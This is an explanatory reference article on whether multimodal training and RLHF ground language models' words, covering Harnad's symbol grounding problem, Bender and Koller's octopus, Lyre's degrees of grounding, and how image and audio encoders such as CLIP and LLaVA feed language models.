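# Perceptual and social grounding in multimodal and RLHF-trained language models: how much these methods supply

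## What does it mean for a model's words to be grounded?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict which piece of text is likely to come next, and it produces text by repeating this prediction. Its words are *grounded* to the extent that they are connected to what they are about and to the people who use them, not only to other words. More generally, grounding connects a representation to something other than representations of the same kind. There are several kinds of grounding, and it comes in degrees.

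A child who learns "dog" with a dog in the room connects the word to the animal. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about whether a system trained only on text can make such a connection. Developers have since added two kinds of training that many people credit with supplying it. Training on images, sound and video might connect a model's words to things that can be seen and heard, which is called perceptual grounding. Training on people's judgments of a model's answers might connect its words to how a community uses and corrects them, which is called social grounding.

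### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses an older style of AI, in which a program combines symbols using explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program can handle the symbol "horse" correctly even though nothing inside it connects the symbol to horses. A person can read the output as being about horses, but then the meaning comes from the reader. Harnad asked how meaning could belong to the system itself.

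Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of unfamiliar characters would lead you only to more unfamiliar characters, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. This is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages, because they already had a first language and experience of the world to work from. Now suppose you had to learn Chinese as your *first* language from that dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same situation.

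Harnad argued that the proposal to ground a program's symbols by connecting it to cameras understates the difficulty, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a mind has to do. He proposed grounding symbols in two layers of representation. "Iconic" representations are internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and they let a system tell two horses apart. They don't let it recognise a horse *as* a horse, because the icons of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. That requires "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. The names of these categories become the elementary symbols, and the system can use them to define further words in strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate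 for learning the features.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as a neural language model, cannot learn meaning, even in principle. It defines meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that people can use $e$ to evoke. Understanding $e$ means recovering $i$ from it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open, so a learner that sees only the expressions doesn't have enough information to learn the relation.

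Bender and Koller's octopus has become the best-known thought experiment about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" or "rope" with actual objects, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do to similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to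 get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

The octopus thought experiment has aged badly as a prediction about behaviour. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus ought to do better still. The paper therefore retells the story so that A may never notice that the octopus has replaced B. The question is then whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what A reads into them. A's inability to tell the difference doesn't answer this, because the question is no longer about performance.

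Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than its reputation, because it applies only to systems that learn from form alone. They describe another learner that gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and point out that we could hardly expect it to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They allow that a system could learn meaning if developers supplied that link, or some signal of whether an utterance succeeded, to the extent that the extra data represent what speakers intend. Captioned images and human feedback are both candidates for such data. But the evidence they cite on children is a reason not to expect too much from sights and sounds. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

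### How these models learn

Almost all of a model's exposure to language comes in *pre-training*. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model estimates a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *multimodal training*, developers add images, sound or video. An encoder, another network, turns a picture into vectors that the language model can process alongside its vectors for words, and the model learns from paired material such as captioned photographs. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is part of post-training, the later stages of training. People compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would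 prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well while keeping it reasonably close to its earlier behaviour.

Pre-training gives nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. A model's vector for "coconut" is therefore less arbitrary than a symbol in the programs Harnad had in mind, since its position reflects how people use the word. But only other words determine that position. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this new version of Harnad's problem the *vector grounding problem*, and before answering it they distinguish the things people have meant by "grounding".

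### Five senses of the word

They find five senses in circulation. The examples below are mostly theirs.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world it is about | "Paris" and the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations inside the same system | "football" and the sight of a pitch, or the movement of kicking |
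| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried male" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations of what they are saying | a listener asks the speaker to repeat a garbled sentence |
| Epistemic | words and a store of information | MYCIN, an early medical program, checks symptoms against its rules about blood infections |

Much confusion comes from mistaking one row's sense of grounding for another's. A chatbot that looks things up in a database before it answers has epistemic grounding, and its makers may advertise it as "grounded", but Harnad's question still applies to every entry in the database.

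Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers that question. Linking "horse" to an internal image of a horse links one representation to another, and leaves open what connects the image to horses. If the connection is resemblance, then resemblance does the grounding, and the word gets its grounding only through the image. So on their view, Harnad's own remedy falls short. Databases have the same problem, and so does conversation, because two people can only calibrate words that already have some content. Relations between words may be enough for a logical term like "and", whose meaning is arguably exhausted by the inferences it licenses, but not for much else. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees with them that referential grounding is the sense that matters for it.

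The elimination seems right as an account of what makes a representation about anything at all, but the remaining senses still matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the same word can connect to the world differently for different speakers, who then have to work out in conversation whether they mean the same thing. The knowledge that speakers share, and know they share, is their *common ground*. A model could refer to things perfectly well and still be bad at building common ground. Reference also falls well short of understanding or consciousness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about either.

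### Grounding by degrees

In *Understanding AI*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2024) takes a dimension of grounding from each of the main families of theories of meaning, rather than choosing a single sense of the term.

The idea of *functional* grounding comes from theories that define an item's meaning as its role in a system. A bishop in chess is the piece that moves and captures along diagonals, and it doesn't have to correspond to anything outside the game. Lyre credits DeepMind's program MuZero with functional grounding in chess because it learned such roles by playing against itself, without being given the rules. He contrasts it with Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely through built-in heuristics and brute search, so playing well isn't enough for functional grounding on his account.

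*Social* grounding comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from their use in a community's shared practices. By this standard, MuZero does not really *play* chess, since playing is something people do together and in public. *Causal* grounding comes from theories that a word refers to something because a causal chain connects the two.

Lyre judged that the language models of early 2024 had "a decent functional, a weak social, and an indirect causal grounding". Their functional grounding comes from the patterns they extract from text. Their social grounding is weak because they take part in a community's talk but not in its other activities, though Lyre thinks the strongest models were already comparable to young children in this respect and that RLHF had given them a first kind of social grounding. Their causal grounding is indirect because they learn from what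 people write about their dealings with the world. Lyre puts most weight on evidence that models form *world models*, internal representations whose structure resembles that of parts of the world. He concludes that language models understand language "at least in an elementary sense".

Coelho Mollo and Millière are not willing to go this far, though part of the disagreement is about classification. Lyre's functional grounding largely overlaps with their relational grounding, which they think leaves a system's words connected only to other words. Lyre counts it as real progress along one of several dimensions. He has a good case for chess, but the case is much less clear for coconuts, where a role in a network of words may be useful to a system without being any part of a connection to coconuts themselves.

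Treating grounding as a matter of degree helps clarify what pictures and bodies could add. Lyre imagines a man, Papageno, who grew up in a bare room with no direct contact with the outside world. In the first version, he has books, newspapers, radio and a telephone, but no pictures. His words connect to the world through the people who wrote and spoke them, which Lyre considers essentially the position of a text-only language model. In the second version, he also has pictures, perhaps video. His contact with the world is richer, but it still comes through media that could be fake. The third Papageno perceives the world directly but cannot move, like a patient with locked-in syndrome. The fourth has a working body and can act. Lyre offers this only as a rough sequence and sees no point in it where direct causal grounding suddenly begins.

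A model that takes images as input is somewhere around the second Papageno on this scale, because people chose what to photograph and how to caption it. But pictures do shorten the chain in one respect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an image, unlike most words, shares properties such as shape with its subject.

In the first version of the story, Papageno has a telephone, so he can ask someone what a coconut is, misunderstand the answer and have the other person correct him. A model in pre-training can't do this, because it only receives text that other people wrote for each other. The analogy therefore makes the model's situation look better than it is. The rest of the sequence leaves out this difference because it deals only with perception and movement. More input and the chance to ask are separate improvements, and a method can provide one without the other.

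### Four tests

The rest of this reference judges multimodal training and RLHF by four tests. They are its own yardsticks, put together from several theories.

1. *Does the training carry information about the world?* Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A photograph of a dog depends on the dog in a similar way, and a written description depends on it too, by way of the writer.
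2. *Does the model use that information?* A model may receive a picture and answer from what its reading has led it to expect. If swapping the picture for another never changes the answer, the information arrived and went to waste.
3. *Does the world decide what counts as an error?* In next-token prediction the text decides. A model that correctly predicts a false sentence has made no error by that standard.
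4. *Can the model act or ask, and be corrected?* Papageno's telephone counts here, and so does his body in the fourth version.

The first three tests follow the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on. On these theories, every effect carries some information about its cause, so a state represents something only if the system also uses that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, but they also fire at some optical illusions where no edge exists. We can call that a mistake because evolution selected them for detecting edges. Theories that explain content by what a state was selected to do are called *teleosemantic*. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) reduces these requirements to two conditions. The system's states must have the right informational relations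 to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that RLHF can supply such a history.

The fourth test draws more on Wittgenstein, on research into how people establish common ground in conversation, and on the evidence about children that Bender and Koller cite. On a teleosemantic view, reference does not require passing this test, but the test can still bear on the third. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot-control models, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of the internal states in these models persist because they help the system choose actions that work, and whether an action works depends on the world.

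A more formal scheme with overlapping aims appeared in October 2026. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, ask the auditor to declare a standard first, which may concern what words pick out, what inferences they support, or what social norms govern them. The audit then asks:

- whether the mechanisms that interpret words belong to the system, and whether it learned them
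- whether single words, and then combinations, mean what the standard says they should
- whether a given mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that reason
- how far meanings shift under disturbance
- whether the system copes with combinations it has not met before

They try this out on a small simulated agent that follows two-word commands such as RED WEST, where the colour names a landmark and the direction says which way to go from it. The agent interprets all six single words accurately and succeeds on seven of the eight commands. It fails on RED WEST, one of two that the researchers had withheld from training, even though simply adding up its own interpretations of "red" and "west" would have landed it in the right place. To measure present contribution they switch a mechanism $M$ off and take the difference in success rates:

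$$\mathrm{ACE}(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{success} \mid M \text{ on}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid M \text{ off})\big]$$

Disabling the agent's processing of the direction word eliminates all seven successes, so the effect is 7/8, or 0.875. This shows that the mechanism matters to the agent's success, but not that training preserved the mechanism *because* it produced this success. Quigley and Maynard mark the agent "uncertified" on that point.

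The second test corresponds fairly closely to Quigley and Maynard's measure of present contribution, and the third to their question about history. Their audit has no clause for acting, asking and being corrected, and they describe the measurement of social meaning as less settled than the rest. But it checks robustness and new combinations, which the four tests do not cover, and it is stricter about evidence. Quigley and Maynard point out that a training objective shows what the training rewarded, but a mechanism may have survived for some other reason. Better answers after preference tuning would not show why it survived either. They suggest retraining a system with altered rewards to see whether the mechanism still emerges, but this is expensive, and outsiders can seldom do it with a commercial model. Most answers to the third test will therefore have to rest on what the training rewarded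 and leave the history of particular mechanisms open.

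## How do images, sound and video enter a language model?

Before a language model can process a photograph or a recording, developers have to turn the pixels or sound waves into vectors of the same length as its word vectors. They can train an encoder to match pictures with captions, attach a ready-made encoder to a finished language model, or train one model on text, images and sound together. These approaches overlap, since many vision-language models contain an encoder trained to match pictures with captions.

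Grounding depends partly on the training objective, which determines what information the vectors need to carry. It also depends on which features of the scene are lost before the input reaches the language model, because later training can't restore them.

### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first trained a network to predict each picture's caption. It learned slowly, because people write such varied things next to pictures that the exact words are hard to guess. So they switched to the easier task of matching each picture with its text. This was four times as efficient as even a simplified version of caption prediction that ignored word order.

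CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, where $N$ was 32,768. The image encoder turns picture $i$ into a vector $u_i$, the text encoder turns text $j$ into a vector $v_j$, and the software scales all the vectors to length 1. Every picture then gets a similarity score with every text in the batch:

$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$$

The number $t$, which CLIP also learns, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

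$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to picture $i$'s own text among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to text $i$'s own picture among all the pictures.

If the first picture in a batch of three scores 5 with its own text and 2 and 1 with the others, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The true text gets a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 0.94, and this row contributes a loss of $-\ln(148.4/158.5)$, about 0.07. Three equal scores would have given a loss of 1.10. In a real batch of 32,768 pairs, blind guessing gives a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, so the model can lower its loss a lot by learning what pictures and texts have in common.

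The loss rewards any feature that helps separate a picture's text from the other 32,767. To pick out "two dogs on a beach" from a random batch, an encoder usually needs to detect only dogs and a beach. The number of dogs matters only if another text in the batch is about one dog or three on a beach, and the direction they face will almost never matter. An encoder may learn such details anyway, but learning them does little to lower the loss.

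The loss also treats every text but the picture's own as wrong, including texts that are true of the picture. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, CLIP pays a penalty for scoring either caption highly with the other photograph, even if both captions fit both. So the world doesn't quite decide what counts as an error here. What decides it is which text happened to appear next to which picture. (Whether the resulting vectors refer to anything is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

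### Attaching an encoder to a language model

CLIP can score a text against a picture, but it can't write one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, therefore connected its image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, and called the result LLaVA. An improved version, LLaVA-1.5, followed later that year in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It handles a picture as follows:

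1. Software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. That gives 336/14 = 24 patches along each side, and 24 × 24 = 576 in all. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.
2. CLIP's encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each vector also reflects what surrounds its patch.
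3. A small two-layer network, the projection, converts each of these into a vector as long as the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA*, a 2024 paper on a bilingual successor, gives this length as 5,120.
4. The language model receives the 576 image tokens along with the tokens of the user's question, and predicts an answer one token at a time.

The loss is the usual one for next-token prediction, but only the answer contributes to it:

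$$L = -\sum_{i}\log p_\theta\big(x_i \mid X_v,\, X_q,\, x_{<i}\big)$$

Here $X_v$ is the picture, $X_q$ the question, and $x_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the projection, which was then a single matrix, on 595,000 captioned pictures. The projection had to convert picture vectors into a form the language model could use, though it had never received a picture. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and adjusted both the projection and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. This is little training by the standards of the field. Even the larger LLaVA-1.5 needed only 1.2 million examples and about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so nearly everything it can do with words comes from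 its earlier training on text. Meta researchers still used a close variant of this method by default in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

In this design the picture is only an input. Using it lowers the loss when it makes the answer easier to predict. If the question and the earlier words of the answer already make the next word likely, ignoring the picture barely raises the loss. A later section looks at how often models ignore it. The loss also doesn't penalize a model for missing something in the picture that the answer doesn't mention.

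An image can lose much of its detail before it reaches the language model. Shrinking a 12-megapixel phone photograph to 336 by 336 leaves less than 1% of its pixels and makes small print unreadable. Liu and colleagues addressed this by cutting large images into tiles, encoding each tile separately, and adding a shrunken copy of the whole image for context.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 survey, goes further and describes visual details smaller than a patch (14 pixels across in LLaVA) as irreversibly lost. That is too strong for LLaVA, since a vector of 1,024 numbers has plenty of room for the 588 pixel values in a patch. Whether a detail survives depends on what the encoder learned to keep, and CLIP's loss did little to reward keeping details that don't help to tell captions apart.

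Many newer models also merge neighbouring patches to save computation, which is a more definite loss. If a tile measures $H$ by $W$ pixels, patches are $P$ pixels wide, and each $D$ by $D$ block of patches becomes one token, then the number of tokens is

$$N = \frac{HW}{D^2P^2}$$

With tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, 14-pixel patches and $D = 2$, this gives 256 tokens per tile, the typical number according to *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 merges more patches into each token. It averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In Qwen3.8, the square is 32 by 32. *ResVision* (2026) probed that model's encoder and found that fine detail within a single token fades, and that counting gets worse once there are more objects than tokens.

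### Training on everything together

Developers now often describe their models as "natively multimodal". The phrase can mean that a model was trained on pictures from the beginning, that it has no separate encoder, or that it learned to predict pictures as well as process them. A model can have any combination of these properties.

Google's open Gemma 4 models take in images in two ways. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Google calls the whole family natively multimodal, yet four of the five sizes have a separate vision encoder, which stayed frozen during pre-training. Only the 12-billion-parameter model has no such encoder, and Google trained it from scratch on text, images and audio. It cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each into a token with little more than one matrix multiplication. Each patch has 6,912 colour values and each token has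 3,840 numbers, so a linear map must lose some information, but the loss may not matter much because neighbouring pixels are usually very similar.

A multimodal model built without a separate encoder can develop something like one in its early layers. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same speech recordings alongside different texts and pictures, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the speech changed. It hardly changed in the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. They then ran the picture, the sound and the question through the early layers separately and joined them only afterwards. On 1,142 questions that require both the picture and the sound, accuracy was as good as when the model processed everything together from the start. Unlike LLaVA's encoder, which was trained separately to match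 images with captions, this one developed along with the rest of the model.

A bigger change comes when a model also has to predict pictures. Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss public institutions, did this for part of its training (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). A separate network, called a tokenizer, replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 codes. These codes join the text tokens in a single vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token in the usual way, whether it is part of a word or part of a picture.

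The tokenizer reduces each block of 16 by 16 pixels from 6,144 bits, at eight bits per colour value, to the 17 bits needed to pick one of 131,072 codes. Its training determines which information survives this compression. It was trained without captions, only to rebuild the pixels as accurately as possible.

LLaVA can make mistakes about a picture only in the words it produces. A model that predicts image tokens is also penalized when its predictions don't match the picture, even in details that nobody mentioned. This is a real step towards making errors depend on the world, but it has limits. The predictions are checked only against the picture, so a staged or computer-generated one serves as well as a genuine one. An unweighted loss also treats every block equally, so a block of empty sky matters as much as one containing a face.

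Apertus 1.5 also shows that predicting pictures is not enough to connect them with words. In the first stage of its multimodal training, the images had no captions and the audio had no transcripts. Xu and colleagues remark that to the model, a tokenised image is "a text document in a language it has not seen before". Bender and Koller's learner, which had English text and photographs but nothing linking the two, was in the same position. The second stage supplied the link through captioned pictures and transcribed speech, and from then on the developers counted only errors in text. The released model can't produce image tokens. It started out as a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and learned from images only later.

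A model can be trained in both directions. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) initially put the text before the picture in 80% of its paired examples, so that the model had to predict the picture from the words, and the picture first in the other 20%. Other groups avoid image codes. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) trained models from scratch with next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, which means adding noise to a picture and training the model to remove it.

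Among makers of closed models, Google has the clearest public record of which of these designs it uses. Its report on the first Gemini models describes them as multimodal from the beginning and able to output images as discrete tokens. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro refers to "native multimodal support", and its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) calls the series "natively multimodal". Both models predate the current Gemini 4. As Gemma 4 shows, a model described in these terms can still have a separate encoder, and Harwath and colleagues class Gemini among the models that have one. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists image input, which any of the designs would provide.

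It is easier to find out how open models work. Apart from Gemma 4 12B, the main open model without separate encoders is Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab. It has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. This description gives readers little information about what the images were or what text came with them, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's documentation of its training data. According to Harwath and colleagues, most multimodal models still follow LLaVA's pattern and join encoders to a language model trained separately on text.

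### From sound waves to tokens

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. Speech models commonly use 16,000 per second, which captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The traditional next step is to make a *spectrogram*, a chart of the sound's energy with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To make one, software divides the recording into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. Most systems use the mel scale, which has narrow bands for low pitches and wide ones for high pitches, roughly like human hearing. The usual spectrogram leaves out phase, the exact alignment of the waves.

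Sound can then follow the same route as pictures. The two smallest Gemma 4 models pass the spectrogram to an audio encoder, which shortens the sequence and produces 25 vectors per second, as *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes. A minute of speech therefore becomes 1,500 tokens. Gemma 4 12B skips the spectrogram and maps each 40 milliseconds of raw sound, or 640 measurements, straight to a vector of 3,840 numbers, which is large enough to hold all the measurements.

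Sound can also become discrete codes. Apertus 1.5 takes sound measured 24,000 times per second and replaces every 600 measurements with one of 4,096 codes. Each second of sound becomes 40 codes of 12 bits each, or 480 bits. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a Chinese model that uses only 12.5 steps per second, but with several layers of codes at each step. Apertus also loses some information for reasons unrelated to the codes. It uses a single channel, so it can't determine where a sound came from. Its software also adjusts every recording to the same peak level, so a whisper and a shout arrive equally loud, although they still differ in other ways.

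After the first stage, Apertus learned about sound mostly from speech paired with transcripts or translations. A transcript is a narrow kind of caption, so training on it penalises the model for getting a word wrong, but not for missing that the speaker was close to tears or that a dog was barking in the next room.

### Video as a series of stills

Most language models that accept video receive it as a series of still pictures. Google's first Gemini report and Google DeepMind's page for Gemma 4 both describe it this way. The model presented in *Dynin-Omni* (2026), which is built around discrete tokens, reuses its image tokens for the sampled frames. Motion reaches the model only as differences between frames, and anything that happens between them is lost, so sampling at one frame per second can miss a blink or a clap entirely.

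Sampling video frames more often uses more tokens, so developers have to trade the detail in each frame against the number of frames. Gemma 4 can use between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image, and its larger versions can take in about 256,000 tokens at a time. At one frame per second and 70 tokens per frame, an hour of video uses 252,000 tokens, which nearly fills that limit. At 1,120 tokens per frame, the video reaches the limit in less than four minutes.

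### What captions leave out

Whichever design developers choose, the model learns to connect pictures with words almost entirely from text that accompanies the pictures, and this text records only what somebody chose to mention. Liu and colleagues give an example from LLaVA's training data, a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. Of its five captions, only one gives the colour of the vehicle, only one describes the car park as underground, one calls the vehicle a van, and none gives the number of people.

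People usually describe a picture for somebody who can see it or who wants the gist, so they leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, as these captions do. But a model can't infer from an omission whether the thing was absent or just not worth mentioning. A model trained only on this photograph and these five captions could miscount the people every time without the error increasing its loss.

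Liu and colleagues made LLaVA's question-and-answer data by giving captions like these, along with the coordinates of boxes around the objects in each picture, to a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. They had it write conversations in the tone of an assistant that could see the picture. For the SUV photograph, it described three people packing together, one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right. The number and positions presumably came from the boxes, but GPT-4 was making a reasonable guess from the captions when it said all three were packing. LLaVA then learned to reproduce answers like this, so whenever such a guess was wrong, the loss penalised LLaVA for describing the picture correctly.

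Text from the web is even messier. Radford and colleagues found that in a public collection of 100 million photographs, many titles were automatically generated filenames and some descriptions were camera settings. When they kept only photographs with a title or description in ordinary English, 15 million remained.

Developers have responded by having models write better captions. Xu and colleagues replaced missing, repetitive and uninformative captions in some of Apertus's data with ones from other vision-language models. Google also used synthetic captions to train its image generator Imagen 4, and explains in the *Imagen 4 Model Card* that they let the model learn small details. Google DeepMind added captions at several levels of detail to the audio and video data for Gemini Omni Flash, which generates video.

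Longer captions leave less unmentioned, but the models that write them also learned about pictures largely from captions, and they can describe things that aren't there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic captions may contain factual errors. The automated checks they describe look for faults such as empty outputs and endless repetition, so a fluent description of a suitcase that isn't in the picture would pass.

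## What does text alone teach about the senses, and what do pictures add?

People often write about how things look, sound and feel, so a model trained only on text gets a lot of second-hand information about the senses. Pictures can add only what the text leaves out. To measure what training on pictures adds, researchers mostly test models on words alone, so that no picture in the test can supply the answer.

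### Sensory structure in text

People who can see perceive orange as close to red and far from blue. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive the colours. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, cite this among the early signs that text carries some of the structure of perception. Text can carry this structure because words for similar colours tend to appear in similar contexts. Writers call sunsets red or orange, for example, but seldom blue. However, the match is only between relations, so a model could get every distance between colours right and still have nothing that connects "red" to a red thing.

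In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed something much broader: as models become more capable, models trained on text and models trained on images represent things in increasingly similar ways, because both kinds of data come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are two kinds of shadow, and a good enough model can recover the shape of the original from either.

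The usual evidence comes from counting neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions. A text model turns each caption into a vector, and an image model does the same with each picture. For item $i$, $N_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ items whose captions are closest to its caption, and $N'_k(i)$ is the set of $k$ items whose pictures are closest to its picture. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

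$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

If the two lists of ten neighbours for a photograph of a spaniel share two items, that photograph scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01 with 1,024 items.

Several papers from 2026 argue that such evidence is too weak for the claim. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement weakens on larger collections of images and mostly reflects broad similarities in meaning. In a small collection, the spaniel's nearest neighbours may be the other dogs, so both models only need to group dogs together. In a very large collection, its nearest neighbours will mostly be other spaniels, so the models have to agree about much finer differences. *Revisiting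 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for biases that come with model size and still found significant agreement about close neighbours, but little sign that the overall arrangements converge.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reconcile such findings by ordering the possible criteria of similarity. The hypothesis is that models agree by the criteria at the top of the order, whereas neighbour overlap is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical worry that some of the measured similarity may be accidental correlation, with no shared reality behind it. It suggests looking at what models do with their representations in tasks, which is close to the second of the four tests. Even with these qualifications, models trained without pictures group captions a little like image models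 group the pictures, which is a modest but still interesting result.

### Telling a text model to see

Isola and Cheung, who had worked on the original hypothesis with Huh, then joined Wang to test whether a prompt could make a text model more similar to models trained on images or sounds. They gave captions of pictures and sound recordings to the largest model in Qwen3, a family of open text-only models. Some prompts asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some to imagine hearing it, and some did neither. The model continued each caption for 128 tokens. They averaged its internal states over the continuation and compared the resulting neighbours with those in two encoders, one trained only on images and the other only on sounds.

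The cue to "see" made the model's internal states more similar to the image encoder's and less similar to the sound encoder's, and the cue to "hear" did the reverse. This happened only when the model generated text. In internal states taken before generation, the cues lowered the similarity.

Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean-Chinese cultural centre. When cued to see, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other dishes. Removing the sensory words from such descriptions lowered the similarity to the encoders. Adding ten random visual words to the captions also lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene.

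Wang and colleagues also gave a text-only model captions of pictures and asked it yes-or-no questions about the pictures. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1.

The word "perceive" in the paper's title overstates what the model does. The caption is all the model receives from the scene, and the cue gets it to write out what such things usually look like. This is real knowledge about the visible world, learned from text alone, but the model can't use it to find out that this particular cook forgot the omelette.

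### Which texts help a model with pictures

Han and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments to find the sources of this knowledge. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, attached an image encoder to each, and tested the models on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The scores depend on the pictures as well as the text, but the later training was the same in the comparisons between mixtures, so differences in the scores should come from the text.

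Text describing the visible world helped, but the benefit levelled off after a small amount. Text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the blend. The best blend for questions about pictures was roughly 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. The differences were small. Average accuracy ranged from 30.7% to 32.7% across the blends tested, and when Han and colleagues trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each, the one whose blend was designed with vision in mind scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for the other.

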